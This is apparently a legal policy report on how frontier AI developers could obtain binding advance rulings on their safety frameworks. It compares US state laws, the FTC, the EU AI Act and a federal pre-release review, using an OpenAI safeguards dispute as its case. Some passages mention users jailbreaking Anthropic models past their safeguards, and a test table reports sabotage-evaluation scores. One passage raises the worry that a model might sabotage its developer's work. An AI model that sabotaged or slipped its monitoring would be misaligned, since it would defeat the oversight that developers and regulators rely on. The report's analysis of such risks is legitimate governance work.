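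An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" through rulemaking, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The enacted law does not give the Attorney General that power.

The Legislature saw some value in early certainty. When the Department of Technology reviews the definitions, it must consider whether a company can tell before training or deploying a model that the law will apply to it, "with an aim toward allowing earlier determinations if possible". But this only helps a company find out whether it is covered, not what its framework requires.

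Under section 12519 of the Government Code, California's Attorney General writes formal legal opinions for legislators, state agencies and certain local officials, but a company cannot request one. A legislator could ask a general question about SB 53, such as whether an appendix counts as part of a framework. Courts give these opinions considerable weight but do not have to follow them.

The state's administrative procedure law has a process for obtaining binding readings, but it probably does not apply to SB 53. Under section 11465.20 of the Government Code, anyone may ask an agency how a statute within its "primary jurisdiction" applies to specified facts. If the agency chooses to answer, its decision binds in the same way as its other decisions. The Attorney General, however, files SB 53 cases in court for a judge to decide.

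The remaining option is to go to court. California judges can declare a party's legal duties before any breach, and such a judgment would bind the Attorney General. The developer would first have to show an actual controversy. OpenAI would have found that hard in February 2026, when the Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating. A lawsuit would also take far longer than the few weeks a developer might be willing to delay a release.

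### What an informal letter from California would be worth

Nothing in SB 53 stops the Attorney General's staff from answering a developer's question informally. How much the answer helped would depend on what the state later accused the developer of doing.

SB 53's ban on misleading statements about compliance exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that described its plan accurately and then publicly repeated the staff's interpretation would have a strong defence.

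There is no similar exemption for failing to follow the framework. If a court rejected the staff's interpretation, the developer would have broken the law despite the letter. It could still argue for a smaller penalty, because the amount depends on the severity of the violation. It could also make the estoppel and fair-notice arguments that companies use when an agency has misled them. An informal letter would therefore protect a developer's statements about its compliance better than its conduct.

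A developer that amends its clause instead of asking for a binding reading must publish any material change and a justification for it within 30 days. It can use the justification to put its interpretation on record. But courts must construe SB 53 liberally in favour of its purposes, so a developer that chooses the narrowest interpretation of a duty risks having a court reject it.

### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025, she complained that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act closer to SB 53.

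Unlike California, New York created a specialist regulator, a new office within the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which oversees banks and insurers. The office will administer the law and can adopt regulations to implement it, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. It could presumably use this power to define a disputed term for all developers or set up a procedure for answering individual questions.

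The department already has some experience answering individual questions. Lawyers at the state's Insurance Department, which became part of DFS in 2011, answered written questions about insurance law for years and published many of their replies. The insurance regulations still have a part headed "Promulgation of Regulations; Opinions", according to the index in vLex's *Chapter I. General Provisions*.

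It is less clear whether the department could extend this practice to AI. The RAISE Act is in the General Business Law, not the insurance or banking law. But according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Financial Services Law Section 302*, the head of DFS may make regulations interpreting those laws "or any other applicable law", and regulations on the department's own procedures. The RAISE Act could well count as an applicable law, since the AI office reports to the head of DFS.

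A developer might be able to obtain a binding reading without a new regulation. Under section 204 of New York's State Administrative Procedure Act, anyone can petition an agency for a declaratory ruling on how a rule or statute "enforceable by it" applies to particular facts. The agency may decline to rule. If it does issue a ruling, the ruling binds the agency unless a court sets it aside, and the agency can change its position only for the future. This protects a developer more than an SEC no-action letter would.

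The words "enforceable by it" pose a difficulty because accounts differ on who enforces the RAISE Act. The bill's Senate sponsor said the new office would "enforce the law", according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's enforcement authority as broad. PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026), which predates the amendments, assigns enforcement to the state's Attorney General and oversight to the office.

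One section of the law clearly lets the office fine large developers, but only over their disclosure statements. These must list a developer's owners, addresses and contacts, and the fine is $1,000 a day for failing to file a statement or to correct false information (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*). The office could therefore issue a declaratory ruling on a question such as who counts as an owner. If the Attorney General enforces the duty to follow a framework, the office may not be able to rule on that duty, and any ruling it did issue might not bind the Attorney General.

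A developer could also petition the Attorney General, whose office makes its own rules and so may count as an agency under section 204. A favourable ruling would then bind the official who could sue the developer. This is probably the best route to a binding reading in any American state, though the Attorney General would be free to refuse to issue a ruling.

A New York ruling could also influence California. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, the two states now require identical frameworks, so a developer can publish one document for both. California would not have to accept New York's interpretation of a sentence in that document, but it would have to explain why it interpreted the same sentence differently. The RAISE Act doesn't relieve a developer of duties under any other law, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General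 Business Law Section 1424*.

### Illinois

Illinois divides enforcement in much the same way. Under the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), only the Attorney General can sue a developer for breaking its framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The state's emergency management agency can issue fines, but only over disclosure statements like New York's.

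The Illinois Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency set up a procedure for declaratory rulings on the statutes it enforces. The emergency agency could set one up for disclosure statements, but probably not for safety frameworks, because it does not enforce them.

SB 315 also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, and describe any material deviations and the reasons for them. An auditor that found a clause like OpenAI's would have to decide what it meant, and the developer would have to publish the report within 30 days, with redactions. The developer would then know, before its next release, how the auditor understood the clause, but the Attorney General could still disagree.

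Illinois and California allow one kind of advance assurance, which applies to all developers. Either state can designate a federal rule or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as its own. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, and the state treats the developer as complying as long as it follows that standard.

In California, this assurance covers only the duty to report incidents. The Illinois law deems the developer "in compliance with this Act", which would include the duty to follow its own framework, but the federal document must also require independent audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* interprets the Illinois provision more cautiously, to mean that meeting the federal standard satisfies the "corresponding requirements" of the state law. Either way, a designation would not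 settle what a developer's own framework meant. A developer that failed to meet the federal standard would also violate the state law.

### Colorado's opinion letters

Colorado's privacy law offers a model for how a state legislature could solve the problem. It authorises the Attorney General to make rules for issuing opinion letters to businesses, including a defence for a business that relies on a letter in good faith (section 6-1-1313 of the Colorado Revised Statutes). The Attorney General adopted rules on these letters in December 2024.

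An AI developer could use this procedure to ask, for instance, whether it needs consent to train a model on Coloradans' conversations. The procedure covers only privacy questions, so the developer could not ask about a commitment to monitor a model for sabotage.

In Colorado, the Attorney General both gives the opinion and enforces the law, which avoids the division of powers in New York and Illinois. District attorneys can also enforce the law, but private individuals cannot sue under it, so a good-faith defence can apply against everyone who could bring a case. California could add a similar provision to SB 53 without creating a new agency.

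### Asking the FTC about a safety promise

Apart from pre-release review of models under Executive Order 14409, the most obvious federal route is an FTC advisory opinion. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, and a published safety commitment is a statement that customers might rely on. A developer could describe its planned release, quote its commitment and ask the commissioners whether going ahead would be deceptive. The question is probably novel enough to qualify, and a favourable answer would protect the developer if it relied on that answer in good faith.

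The answer might still not settle what the commitment meant. In deception cases the FTC asks how a reasonable consumer would understand a statement, and its 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception* holds a seller responsible for every reasonable interpretation. If reasonable customers could have understood the disputed clause as the Midas Project did, showing that its own interpretation was also reasonable would not have helped OpenAI.

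The FTC might also have found that the clause did not matter to customers, because it concerned the use of models inside OpenAI. A statement is deceptive only if it is likely to affect a consumer's decision, so OpenAI would have received a favourable answer without learning what safeguards its framework required.

The FTC could also refuse to answer. Its rules discourage opinions on conduct already the subject of a proceeding involving another government agency, and California's November suit against OpenAI could count as such a proceeding.

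Even a clear and favourable opinion would bind only the FTC. California enforces SB 53 itself, and the duties in that law apply in addition to duties under other laws. The opinion would also give less protection than it appears to, because even without an opinion the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement.

### The Public Citizen suit

Private plaintiffs are a separate risk. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). Relying on California's laws against unfair business practices, the nonprofits want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

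California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. A private plaintiff who has lost money or property to such a practice can ask for an injunction or the money back, but not for damages. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet the loss requirement if it diverted staff time to respond to a practice that threatened its mission. Nonprofits can therefore sometimes sue even if they have never bought anything from the defendant.

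An FTC opinion would not stop such a suit. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that a defendant has a safe harbour only if another law bars the claim or clearly permits the conduct, and an agency's letter does neither. The court also looked to FTC precedents for guidance on what is unfair between competitors, so an FTC opinion might persuade a judge, who could still reject it.

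A letter from California's own Attorney General would not be enough either, because district attorneys and some city attorneys can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law. A private plaintiff might also sue under that law, using a breach of SB 53 as the "unlawful" practice. Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's civil penalties, but the statute does not explicitly bar private claims based on the same breach. Illinois's SB 315 limits private suits more explicitly, stating that nothing in it creates a private right of action.

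A ruling on a safety commitment would also do little to address Public Citizen's suit, which seeks to stop the development of frontier models altogether. A company could comply fully with its framework and still face the argument that building the model is unfair to the public.

Whether a ruling is worth the delay depends heavily on the risk of an injunction. SB 53 provides only a fine for breaking a framework, so an injunction would have to come from another law, such as the Unfair Competition Law. A ruling limited to SB 53 would therefore leave the developer exposed to an injunction, the most expensive outcome.

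### The European Union

The EU's AI Act makes the European Commission the regulator of the most capable general-purpose models. A company that used at least 10^25 computing operations to train a model deployed in the EU must follow the Act's safety requirements unless the Commission's AI Office gives it a waiver, as Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff.

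Article 52 of the Act sets out the procedure for that waiver. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue in the notice that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, meaning no risk of large-scale harm across the EU. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it rejects them and the safety requirements apply. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative, and the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

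The result is a formal decision that a developer can challenge in court, but it settles only whether the model belongs in the regulated category and does not interpret a safety commitment. The developer of one of the world's most capable models is also unlikely to persuade the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk. Because the question depends on evidence about the model, the Commission could rarely answer it quickly from the text alone.

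Article 57 of the EU's AI Act offers protection that looks more like an advance ruling. It requires EU countries to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI systems under a national authority's supervision. A company that keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith will not receive an administrative fine for breaking the Act, but it remains liable for any damage it causes to others.

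A sandbox would be useful to a company building a product such as a system to screen job applicants, but it is less useful for a frontier safety framework. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, national authorities give guidance on AI systems, while the Commission alone enforces the duties for general-purpose models and has a separate power to fine their developers. A developer that followed a national authority's advice about its chatbot could not safely assume that the Commission would accept the safeguards on the underlying model.

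Article 55 of the Act deals with those safeguards more directly. Most leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which describes how to comply. A company that has not signed, such as Meta, must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". Kodama and Chen quote Commission guidelines that suggest comparing the company's measures with the code's, and warn that a company outside the code may receive more requests for information. The Commission would have to judge whether the safeguards were adequate, but Article 55 doesn't require it to do so before release or prevent it from changing its mind.

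Article 93 comes closest to providing a binding reading. If the AI Office opens a formal dialogue with a developer about a model's systemic risk, the developer can offer commitments to reduce that risk. The Commission may then make those commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. For example, if the Commission was worried that a model might sabotage its developer's work, the developer could offer to monitor all internal use in real time. If the Commission made that commitment binding and declared the matter closed, the developer would know what it had to do and that the Commission was satisfied.

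Such a decision from the Commission would settle more than most American letters, but even a favourable one would not bind California. The AI Office also has to open the dialogue, so a developer has no right to a decision before launch. And the decision would create new obligations, whereas a developer with an ambiguous clause mainly wants to know what it has already promised.

The table compares the possible routes under current law, including New York's from January 2027.

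| Route | Who could answer | Whom the answer would bind | What it could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The Attorney General's staff, informally | Nobody, formally | Any question the staff chose to answer |
| New York, declaratory ruling | The DFS office or possibly the Attorney General | The agency that issued it | Statutes and rules which that agency enforces |
| Illinois, declaratory ruling | The emergency management agency, if it creates a procedure | At most, that agency | Probably only disclosure statements |
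| Colorado opinion letter | The Attorney General | Nobody directly, but it can support a good-faith defence | Privacy |
| FTC advisory opinion | The commissioners | The FTC, for past good-faith reliance | Whether a safety promise is deceptive |
| AI Act, Article 52 | The European Commission | The Commission and the developer | Whether a model counts as a systemic risk |
| AI Act, Article 57 | A national authority | Authorities that could otherwise impose fines | AI systems tested in a sandbox |
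| AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission | The Commission and the developer | New commitments offered during a formal dialogue |

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a draft bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, would give the federal government much of the responsibility for frontier AI, but it contains no procedure for advisory opinions or rulings. The draft is dated 22 July 2026, has no bill number, and was still a proposal in early December.

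Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. The Under Secretary would also define when a change to a model is a "substantial modification", which requires a new safety report, and when a change to a framework is a "material modification", which the developer must publicly justify. These rules would answer some questions for every developer at once. They would also make a later ruling more natural, because a developer could ask the government to interpret its own rules.

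Under the bill, a developer that broke its framework could owe up to $1 million for each day the violation continued, so the maximum for a 180-day violation would be $180 million. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation and does not count each day as a new violation. If a developer had a 10 per cent chance of incurring the maximum penalty for a 180-day violation, waiting 30 days for a ruling that removed the risk would be worthwhile under the bill if the delay cost less than $600,000 a day. Under SB 53, the delay would have to cost less than about $3,300 a day.

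The largest developers would also need a licensed private verifier to assess their safety measures at least every six months. These are developers that, over the previous three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. After receiving the verifier's report, the developer would have 14 days to describe the corrective action it had taken or planned. The verifier would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that action was adequate.

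This resembles an advance ruling in some respects, because the verifier would assess a plan the developer had not yet carried out. If the verifier later concluded that the developer's description had become inaccurate, it would have to file a new report within seven days. But the verifier's opinion would not bind any official, and it would mainly address whether the model's benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks, a much broader question than what a clause means.

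The bill would give licensed verifiers a defence for following official guidance, but would give developers no similar defence. A verifier would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by its wilful misconduct. It could defeat a claim of wilful misconduct by showing that it followed its legal duties and the Under Secretary's regulations, guidelines and recommendations.

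A developer would get its clearest answer from the government in an emergency. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would have to state the criteria for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them. The developer could apply at any time to have the order lifted and would get a decision within 14 days. A developer that wanted to know in advance whether its safeguards complied would have no right to a decision.

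The Commerce Department might be able to fill this gap with a declaratory order under the Administrative Procedure Act. But the federal Attorney General would bring the penalty cases, as could any state attorney general who had opted in, and a Commerce order would not clearly bind them. Congress would need to provide for that in the bill, and could do so as it did for employers who follow the Labor Department's rulings.

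The bill would also stop states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in areas such as transparency and audits. It is unclear whether "new" covers SB 53, which is already in force. States could still apply general laws that do not target AI developers, so a suit like Public Citizen's could continue.

Some advocates would oppose giving a federal ruling wider effect. The advocacy group ARI argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that complying with a federal regime should not create "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law. It points out that developers have weakened or allegedly reinterpreted their safety commitments. This is a good reason not to let a ruling defeat an injured person's claim, but a weaker reason to deny a developer protection from penalties sought by the same government that issued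 the ruling.

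## Is the US government's pre-release model review an advance ruling?

The federal government already examines some frontier models before release. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". This resembles an advance ruling because a company asks about its own product before launch. But the government only classifies the model's capabilities and does not interpret the developer's commitments. If the order had existed in February, OpenAI could have asked whether GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous in cybersecurity, which it already assumed, but it still would not have known what its clause required.

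### What the order lets a developer ask

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it, after consulting other officials. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), notes that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian regulator.

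The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a developer may not learn its own result. They also had to design a voluntary framework with the industry, under which a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners";
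- help the government choose those partners, which get the model early.

Under the order, the 30 days run up to the model's release to trusted partners, which can be weeks before the public release. News reports often describe them as running up to the public release instead. Even the earlier date may be too late for a commitment about internal use, since the developer's staff may already be using the model. An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The LessWrong post *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* welcomed the cut because 90 days is longer than an entire product cycle.

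Two other provisions limit the order's legal effect. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer cannot use it to hold officials to a favourable answer. Most executive orders contain a clause like this, so it does not suggest that officials plan to go back on their answers.

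A developer can refuse to hand over its model, but this would probably delay the NSA's classification rather than prevent it. The NSA would find it hard to test an unreleased model without the developer's help, but once the model is on sale, the agency can test it like any other customer. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, complained that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026).

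### How the government intervened in June and July

The government delayed or restricted releases by two companies before the framework was ready. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic took both models offline to comply. They stayed offline for more than two weeks, according to ChinaTechNews' *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026).

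The department was reacting to a report that users had jailbroken the models, getting past their safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it wasn't based on a formal testing process or agreed threshold, and came after customers had started using the models.

The legal basis was also doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog describes the export regulations as a "strained fit". Companies can get a kind of advance ruling by asking the Commerce Department how those regulations classify a product (15 CFR 748.3). But in May 2025 the department rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. So a request before launch probably would not have warned Anthropic.

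On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The same day, OpenAI announced that only administration-approved customers could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). OpenAI objected to making this kind of process "the long-term default". It released the model widely on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch.

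Google took part with less trouble. On 21 July it said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

In September, the White House also reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from British government testers until it had taken steps to secure American systems (Reuters, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026).

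### The unpublished framework

A White House official said the framework was complete by its deadline at the start of August, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went over it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and some smaller companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House planned to give the details only to participating companies.

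Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed sources. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), the framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. Nolan's source said officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". If so, even a developer that has read the framework may not be able to tell whether its model is covered. These criteria also seem broader than those in the order, which mentions only cyber capabilities.

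Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, and the developer's own employees would have limited access to it. This might restrict internal use for up to a month. OpenAI's disputed clause also concerned internal use, but this restriction would come from the government's security rules and would apply whatever the developer had promised.

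The framework exempts lower-cost "open" models, which anyone can download, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Nolan reports that some people argue the exemption could hurt the companies that make open models, because customers might prefer a model the government had approved. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The companies that have seen the framework therefore have an advantage like the one that law firms with many SEC clients had before the SEC published its no-action letters.

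A coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. The White House had not done so by 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, or by 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

Some secrecy makes sense because publishing a hacking test could help attackers and let developers train their models to score just below the threshold. But the order classifies only the benchmarking process. The White House could publish the definitions, the procedure and the effect of a decision without revealing any test questions.

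### Is the review really a licence?

The Center for American Progress, a think tank, makes the fullest case that the review is voluntary "in name only" in its paper *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models off the market, and two weeks later OpenAI accepted a request to limit its launch. In July, Axios reported that the administration had given GPT-5.6 a "green light". The think tank argues that these steps together amount to licensing without explicit authority from Congress.

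Critics of regulation have made the same complaint. Nolan reported that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, accused the administration of creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' AI releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), ChinaTechNews' repost of the CNBC story. The story also cited two people who said the administration was deciding which organisations could use new models. Choosing a product's first customers differs slightly from approving its release, but the difference would matter little to a company waiting to sell to everyone else.

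One contributor to Just Security, a legal website, argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit because the order invokes no statute. Another article there calls the benchmark a sturdy foundation but criticizes the review as too weak because it isn't binding.

A developer can legally release a model without the review, so the review is not formally a licence. In practice, it seems to have worked rather like one for OpenAI. Altman said publicly that the company had planned an open launch but limited it at the government's request. The Center for American Progress infers from the sequence of events that OpenAI agreed because it feared being treated as Anthropic was, but this is less certain. Both episodes happened before the framework was complete, so they may not show how officials use it now.

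Even if the review works like a licence, it lacks one of a licence's main benefits, which is that a company can show the licence to anyone who questions its right to operate. The public learned of OpenAI's "green light" from a news report.

### The accord and the task force

In late September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Clayton headed the SEC when its staff issued the TurnKey Jet letter.

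The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle the technology (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). That period ends in mid-February 2027. The task force commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".

The members discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Defence undersecretary Emil Michael, one of the vice chairs, is to build a system for developers to warn the government about hacks, jailbreaks and other incidents.

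Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Such a body could define common terms and perhaps answer its members' questions about them. Its answers would bind a government enforcer only if a law or an agency gave them that effect.

### How the review compares with an advance ruling

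The table compares the review with the main features of an advance ruling, based on the order and press reports on the framework.

| Feature | Does the review have it? |
|---|---|
| An answer about one company's plan | Partly: the NSA classifies a particular model, but may not share its assessment |
| An answer before the company acts | Yes, if the developer asks early enough |
| Stated criteria | No: the benchmark is classified and the framework is unpublished |
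| An interpretation of a legal duty | No: the NSA measures capability against a threshold |
| Reliance | No: the order creates no enforceable right |
| Limits on revocation | None in the order |
| Publication | No |
| Review by a court | The order provides none |

The nearest equivalent to the review is probably a customs ruling, because both put a product into a category. But an importer has two advantages that a developer lacks. The importer can read the tariff categories before asking, and Customs must give public notice before changing an established ruling.

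Unlike most advance rulings, the review involves testing. The FTC and the health department's inspector general avoid questions that need extensive testing, whereas the order has the NSA test models. The review could therefore help establish the facts in a dispute like OpenAI's, though only to a limited extent. The unresolved question in February was whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, but the order calls for a test of cyber capability. If a model completed a long simulated attack on its own, that would be some evidence of autonomy, but the score would be classified, so OpenAI could not have quoted it in answering the Midas Project.

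By contrast, OpenAI was able to publish findings about GPT-5.3-Codex from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's civilian testing unit. A White House directive has since weakened that unit, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

A classification may also go out of date. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* points out that fine-tuning and other late training steps can change what a model can do, and argues that any trigger for review should come with a way to detect such changes. Asking for nearly finished models reduces the problem before launch, but the order does not address whether developers should resubmit a model after updating it.

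A developer that disagreed with the NSA would struggle to get help from a court. Section 5(c) does not prevent a lawsuit under another law, such as the Administrative Procedure Act. But the label has no direct legal consequences, so a court might decide that there was nothing to review, as courts have with SEC no-action letters. Export controls have real consequences, but Congress has exempted most decisions about them from review under that Act (50 U.S.C. 4821). Anthropic would probably have had to argue that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

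### Could a favourable result help against a state?

California would not have to accept the result of a federal review. Under SB 53, the question is whether a developer followed its own framework, and the NSA does not consider that question. But a favourable result could be useful evidence about the model.

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can automate attacks on well-defended targets. The NSA finds that the developer's new model falls below the federal threshold, the developer releases it without the safeguards, and the state sues. The developer could cite the finding as evidence that the model lacked the capability. A judge might trust the NSA more than the developer's own tests, because the agency has no commercial interest in the launch. But the federal threshold may differ from the one in the developer's framework, and the judge could not easily compare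 them while the federal one was classified. The developer would probably also need the government's permission to show the assessment in court.

The finding would help more if the state accused the developer of misleading the public about the model's hacking ability. A developer that had repeated the NSA's view would have a good argument that its statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If the NSA had instead classified the model as covered, a developer that knew this would struggle to defend a public statement that the model posed little cyber risk.

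An informal go-ahead, like the one OpenAI reportedly received in July, would be weaker evidence than a formal finding because outsiders do not know what officials examined or decided. It could still support a request for a smaller penalty by showing that the developer cooperated with the government before launch.

The order does not displace state law either. It builds on a December 2025 order about overriding state AI laws, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI*. But a president generally cannot override a state law without authority from Congress or the Constitution. OpenAI, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes both the order and the state laws as foundations for a federal framework that does not yet exist.

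The task force's incident-reporting system might eventually give developers some protection in California. If the government set it out in a public rule or guidance document, it might become the federal standard that California can accept in place of its own. A developer that followed it would still have to keep the promises in its own framework.

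## What would a ruling on a safety commitment have to contain?

Unlike the federal review, a ruling on a safety commitment would interpret the developer's promise and rely on the developer's facts about the model. It would also have to cover what happens when those facts change, which can happen within weeks for an AI model. The clause in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute is a useful test of whether a regulator could write such a ruling.

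### A hypothetical request

OpenAI never asked for a ruling on GPT-5.3-Codex, and no California official clearly had the power to give a binding one. Suppose the Attorney General did have that power, and OpenAI applied on 5 January 2026, a month before the release. Suppose also that the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's binding framework under SB 53, and that the company already had the test results that OpenAI later published in the system card. The request might look like this:

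Suppose OpenAI requested a ruling on its commitment to have "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", as described in Appendix C.2, for "large-scale internal deployment" of models with High cybersecurity capability. The request would set out two readings. On the first, High cybersecurity capability is enough to trigger the requirement. On the second, the model must also have long-range autonomy, because the column describing the risk mentions the two together. The request would say that OpenAI plans to let employees across the company use GPT-5.3-Codex, and accept that this is a large-scale internal deployment. It would explain that OpenAI is treating the model as High in cybersecurity because it cannot rule that level out. It would also disclose that OpenAI monitors employees' use only after the fact, without claiming that this meets the High standard. OpenAI has no robust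 test for long-range autonomy in this example, so it would attach the evidence it has. It would then ask (a) whether High cybersecurity capability alone triggers the requirement and (b) if autonomy is also necessary, whether OpenAI must assume the model has it until tests rule it out.

OpenAI would have to attach unfavorable results as well as favorable ones, because it could lose the ruling's protection if its account were incomplete. The system card contains both kinds of evidence.

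| Test result | Does it suggest long-range autonomy? |
|---|---|
| The model completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, including one that required long trial and error over an unreliable connection | Yes |
| It was still finding new results after tens of hours in US government tests | Yes |
| It scored 0.88 out of 1 on sabotage tests by the safety company Apollo Research, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2 | Weakly, because the tasks were short and the testers told the model to commit sabotage |
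| It solved none of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios | No |
| When it stopped early in Irregular's other tests, it had often given up or asked for hints | No |

Apollo also warned that the model's improvement might weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on a model's inability to do harm. OpenAI had made that kind of argument about autonomy.

### What the regulator could answer

The Attorney General's office could answer both questions by reading the framework. There are three possible results.

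| Answer | What OpenAI must do before wide internal use |
|---|---|
| High capability alone is enough | Put the misalignment safeguards in place, or make one of the other safety arguments the appendix allows |
| Autonomy is also necessary, and OpenAI must assume it until tests rule it out | The same, until somebody develops a good enough test |
| Autonomy is also necessary, and OpenAI may rely on its own reasonable assessment | Nothing under this clause, as long as its representations are true |

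OpenAI and the Midas Project argued publicly about question (a), but winning that argument would not have been enough for OpenAI. Nobody could show whether the model had long-range autonomy, so the result would then have depended on question (b). The framework's text gives some support to both sides. It allows OpenAI to make a holistic judgement, but it also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, which suggests caution when the tests are poor.

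An unfavourable answer could be expensive. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its newer monitoring system added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the model use it monitored. The February clause probably required a less strict system, but the estimate gives some idea of the potential cost.

The regulator would not decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. It should state this in the ruling, as the IRS does when it rules on one issue in a spin-off. Otherwise OpenAI's customers might take a favourable answer as a finding that the model was safe.

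### Who decides, and whom the ruling binds

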